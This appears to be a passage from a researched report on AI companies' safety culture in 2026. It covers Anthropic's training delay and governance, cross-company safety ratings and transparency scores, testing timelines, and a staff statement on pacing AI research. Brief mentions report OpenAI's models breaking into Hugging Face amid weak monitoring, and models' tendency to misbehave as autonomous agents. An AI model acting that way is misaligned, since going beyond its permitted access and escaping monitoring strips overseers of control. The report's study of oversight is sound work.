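AI also leaves less time for each review. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Unless the number of experienced people who can judge a new model also doubles, each of them has to cover more progress in the same time.

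### A resignation and a statement

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

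Coxon and Hubinger therefore disagreed less about the danger than about whether a responsible person should keep working on the technology. A senior employee was able to name such a figure publicly, which also suggests that Anthropic's staff were freer to speak than many employees elsewhere. In his essay that month, Amodei conceded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

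On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

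The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have wanted the same remedy. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, whose safety record is much worse. Neither point refutes the charge. Mowshowitz had read the filing three weeks earlier and independently concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not.

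Amodei gave the company's fullest answer to this kind of criticism in his second essay, twelve days after the statement. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that this is sometimes true, but writes that at other times Anthropic has not done the right thing or has had little choice.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

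The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, to give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn, and that he would extend it if necessary.

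At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Independent evaluators had already begun working inside the company with access much like an employee's.

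The last step was an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as a small first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants such a law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days at first.

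Forecasters used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
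| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays its progress by only a few days because its research continues. Employees and existing models will keep finding better methods, which the run that starts in January can use. The 14-day wait would delay progress more because it would apply to every new model. Even so, the delay would be limited because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

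These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks that 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. His figures for the wait also assume that it continues throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but not how much security and alignment would improve by then, which Anthropic says is the purpose of the delay. Six weeks of work by 100 additional specialists could be worth more than a three-day delay, though outsiders will need to see the results.

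Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic was now offering to slow to about 85. Both descriptions can be fair, since six weeks may be a large sacrifice for a competitor even if it is small relative to the danger.

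A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the pause if it were a sham. The independent evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they find. The timing also limited the commercial cost of pausing general releases, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2, a strong new model, three weeks earlier. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors clearly did not regard the delay as a disaster.

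Mowshowitz had understood from the October filing that Anthropic would admit evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic had gone somewhat further on its own, though no rule required it to. In July, many AI employees had asked in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) for the means to slow development together, so Amodei also had reason to expect support from the people he most needed to keep.

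### Who could make Anthropic stop

Since Anthropic no longer promises to pause, its caution depends largely on who controls it. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. On most other matters, the founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company.

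Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force a launch, which protects Anthropic from the pressure that a stock market listing usually brings. But the same arrangement equally prevents anyone who wants more caution than the founders do from forcing a delay. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little expertise in AI safety. Anthropic says its trustees should have such expertise.

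The founders have so far used their freedom partly to slow down. The same founders decided in February that a binding promise to stop was a mistake, and they would have to decide in January whether six weeks had been enough.

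## Ratings, disclosures and staff opinion compared across companies

Leaks and lawsuits are a poor basis for ranking companies, since one laboratory may look worse than another only because its staff talk more. A few organisations have scored several companies by a single method, mostly using published documents, which are easier to observe than behaviour inside a laboratory.

### Safety culture on paper

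The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A statement that the company "may" do something scores lower than a commitment to do it.

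Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Most of the 12 companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that others had already written. A company that used the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%.

Three of the criteria concern culture. They cover leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, awareness of risk in everyday work, and protection for staff who speak up. On everyday awareness, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chipmaker Nvidia did best, with 75%, for promising safety drills and interviews in which engineers can describe early signs of trouble. Scores for protecting staff who speak up ranged from 0% to 90%:

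| Company | Whole framework | Culture overall | Everyday risk awareness | Staff who speak up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 58% | 50% | 75% |

Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation in its framework.

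These grades are for written policy, which can differ greatly from conduct, as xAI's result shows. xAI had the second-highest culture score of the 12 companies. It earned half marks for everyday risk awareness after writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. According to former employees, it had two or three people working on AI safety at the time.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that writes well but behaves badly, and underrate one that behaves well but writes badly. Google may have whistleblower protections in a document they did not score. They checked whether a company had promised a process, but not whether the process would work. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third.

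The overall scores are almost useless as a guide to culture because the three culture criteria together contribute 2.5% of the overall score. They account for a tenth of the governance marks, which make up a quarter of the total.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions, but the revised one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The revision also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models, much as OpenAI does. Neither company clearly explained its changes. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons, but too late to affect its score.

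### A panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In July 2026, Anthropic received an overall grade of C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Grades for governance and accountability, the area closest to organisational culture, ranged from B for Anthropic to F for xAI. No company scored above D+ for preparing to keep control of extremely powerful AI.

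In the institute's first index, published in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The leading companies' grades have risen since then, mostly before 2026. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F.

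Some of these grade changes may reflect tiny differences in score, because each letter covers a range. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Meta scored 1.32, just above the 1.3 needed for a D+. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, because it now has 0.65 and a D begins at 1.0. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta and xAI had earned some of the worst possible grades for existential safety in the December edition, and both failed that area again in July.

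The reviewers chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. Some reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, including the computer scientist David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Strict reviewers lower every company's grade, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

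Even the companies' ranking depends partly on what people measure. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which also considered research and disclosure, placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both studies ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it graded the companies before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Google moved its responsibility team, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training. One of its recommendations was that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. The panel also observed that nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell which of the company's internal bodies could halt a release against executives' wishes.

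### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from the training data to the effects of a model after its release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

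The researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so the 17-point fall in the average is not a direct measure of any change in companies' openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

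Comparing the companies' losses partly avoids this problem, because the same new indicators applied to all of them. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. xAI, scored for the first time, tied for last place with a score of 14. Kevin Klyman, a member of the team, took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had already finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

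IBM scored 95, so companies that disclose far less are choosing to do so. But disclosure is easier for IBM, which sells mainly to businesses and has less to lose by describing its models than a company competing at the frontier. Many of the indicators also concern training data, labour and energy use, so a company could lose points on them without becoming any less careful about safety.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) makes a narrower comparison of what 13 providers disclose after releasing a model, such as how people use it and what incidents occur. The researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), and found uneven progress. Providers increasingly share such information privately, which may help regulators but leaves the public no better informed.

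Most of the evidence on late system cards comes from individual cases, such as the delays of about three to six weeks for Muse Spark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. To establish a trend, researchers would need the model and system card release dates for every model, including those whose cards were published on time and drew no attention.

### How long outside testers get

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected what companies have disclosed about outside testers' access before launch. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, while outside testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before release.

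The dataset includes only releases for which somebody disclosed a duration, and companies may be more willing to disclose a long one. Testers who got access seven days before a launch may also have spent less than seven days testing, and their version may have differed from the public one.

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often had to share a single, capped connection to the model, so they could not run large tests even in the time they had. Larger tests also use more computing power and have become very expensive. A fair comparison between companies would therefore need the number of requests each tester could make as well as the number of days.

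### The staff statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several laboratories published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

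They argued that no company or country can slow the field alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back but neither dares to go first. The tools would help only if companies could check that their rivals had slowed down too.

A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* from the day of publication has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these signatories, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta and 18 for all other employers combined, including xAI. The total had reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324.

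These totals are more meaningful as shares of each company's staff, though the headcounts are rough. Based on Anthropic's headcounts in June and September, between 10% and 18% of its employees had signed. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in the spring of 2025 and has grown since, so its share was below 11%. Google and Meta employ so many people who do not work on frontier models that a percentage of their whole workforce would not be very informative.

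A signature count gives the minimum number of people willing to support a statement, but not the number who disagreed, never saw it or were too busy to sign. Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed it. Employees at these two companies could sign without defying their leaders, and a few may have felt they ought to. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, signed anonymously.

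The list is better evidence of agreement across ranks and companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that both senior executives and ordinary staff had signed. The signatories agreed that the world may need a way to slow down, which is a much weaker claim than saying their own employer should slow down now. A high number of signatures therefore does not show whether staff trust their company's release decisions.

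### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". It appeared five days after David Robinson's essay on why he had left OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, had both signed the July statement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stayed in his job after writing in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

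One argument for leaving is that respected safety researchers make a company look careful even when its executives overrule them. Their work can also make models easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next, more capable model. Someone who has left can support regulation openly and advise governments without a communications department's approval.

The main argument for staying is access. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives a warning about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident, and no outsider could have known enough to do that. Much safety research also needs unreleased models and a lot of computing power. If the people who care most about safety leave, the company may replace them with less worried people or not replace them.

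The strength of each argument depends on the person's job. When an engineer who trains more capable models leaves, the company slows down slightly. When a tester leaves, the company may release the same model on the same date with one fewer person looking for faults. A call addressed to everyone who prioritises safety covers both, but it could increase caution in one case and reduce it in the other.

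Whether people leave together also matters. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team after its leaders resigned, whereas it had earlier brought Altman back because staff threatened to leave en masse. Staff who are visibly prepared to leave may therefore have more influence than those who have already left, unless executives conclude that they will never go.

### Do the scores follow size or reorganisation?

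The measures can be set beside what is known of each company's recent history:

| Company | Growth and reorganisation | Panel's grade, December 2025 to July 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very fast growth, no merger | C+ to C+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | Fast growth, nearly five reorganisations in 2026 | C+ to C | −14 |
| Google DeepMind | Slower growth, merger in 2023 and consolidation in 2024 | C to C | −6 (Google) |
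| Meta | New laboratory placed above two older groups in 2025, then job cuts | D to D+ | −29 |
| xAI | Merged with X in 2025 and SpaceX in 2026 | D to F | First scored in 2025 |

Company size does not explain the grades. xAI has the worst grade and was much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, but Google and Meta, which are far larger than all three, have grades between xAI's and those of the other two.

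The faster-growing companies didn't get lower grades either. According to Zeki Data, Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew fastest, followed by OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, and the panel ranked the three companies in the same order. This doesn't show that growth makes companies safer, because two unrelated rankings of three companies will match one time in six.

Reorganisation looks like a slightly more promising explanation. The panel changed its grades for the three companies with the most recent upheaval and kept them the same for the other two. But Meta's grade went up, OpenAI's may have barely moved, and xAI had a scandal over sexualised images that would have hurt its grade under any structure. Meta's large loss of transparency coincided with its 2025 reorganisation, but the company was also becoming less committed to open models that year.

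None of these indexes can measure the effect of Google's merger, because they all began after it. Researchers would need to ask staff the same questions before and after a reorganisation, such as whether they could delay a launch and what happened when they last raised a concern. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts interview employees and read internal records of decisions, with periodic deep assessments of safety culture. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the lowest the peak of current practice. At the next level, auditors would rely less on a company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. Repeating such audits could show whether a merger had changed anything.

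### The gap in evidence about Chinese developers

Chinese companies are almost absent from the evidence about organisational culture. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came from China. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one but had not done so by the time of their study. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek had neither made that promise nor published a framework.

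The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− and DeepSeek an F in July 2026. It noted that all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, because the companies have disclosed little about their own rules. Following the law may make a company's products safer, but a grade based on the law is weak evidence of whether the company's engineers can delay a launch.

Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which deals with the model itself, and the company's security team. This could combine reviewers who know the model with others who are less involved with it. But Alibaba has not published its governance structure, so outsiders don't know whether either team can stop a release. The panel credited Alibaba with better benchmark results than expected and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It graded Alibaba above Meta on current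 harms.

The panel found no progress to highlight at DeepSeek and asked it to publish a safety framework, a governance structure and a whistleblower policy. On transparency, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, both well ahead of xAI. Secrecy is therefore not limited to Chinese companies, and a company can publish a model's weights without being open about how it built or tested the model.

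A tracker published in December 2026 compares the behaviour of the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in safety when models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Alibaba and DeepSeek release open-weight models, but so does Meta. A poor result could come from weaker training or from the lack of a developer's filters, so it is not evidence about how the companies make decisions.

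There is also little testimony from Chinese staff to compare with the leaks and resignations in the United States. Le360 lists ten of the employers whose staff signed the July statement, none of them Chinese. But the statement was addressed to the US government, so an engineer in Hangzhou would have had little reason to sign it, whatever they thought of their employer's caution.
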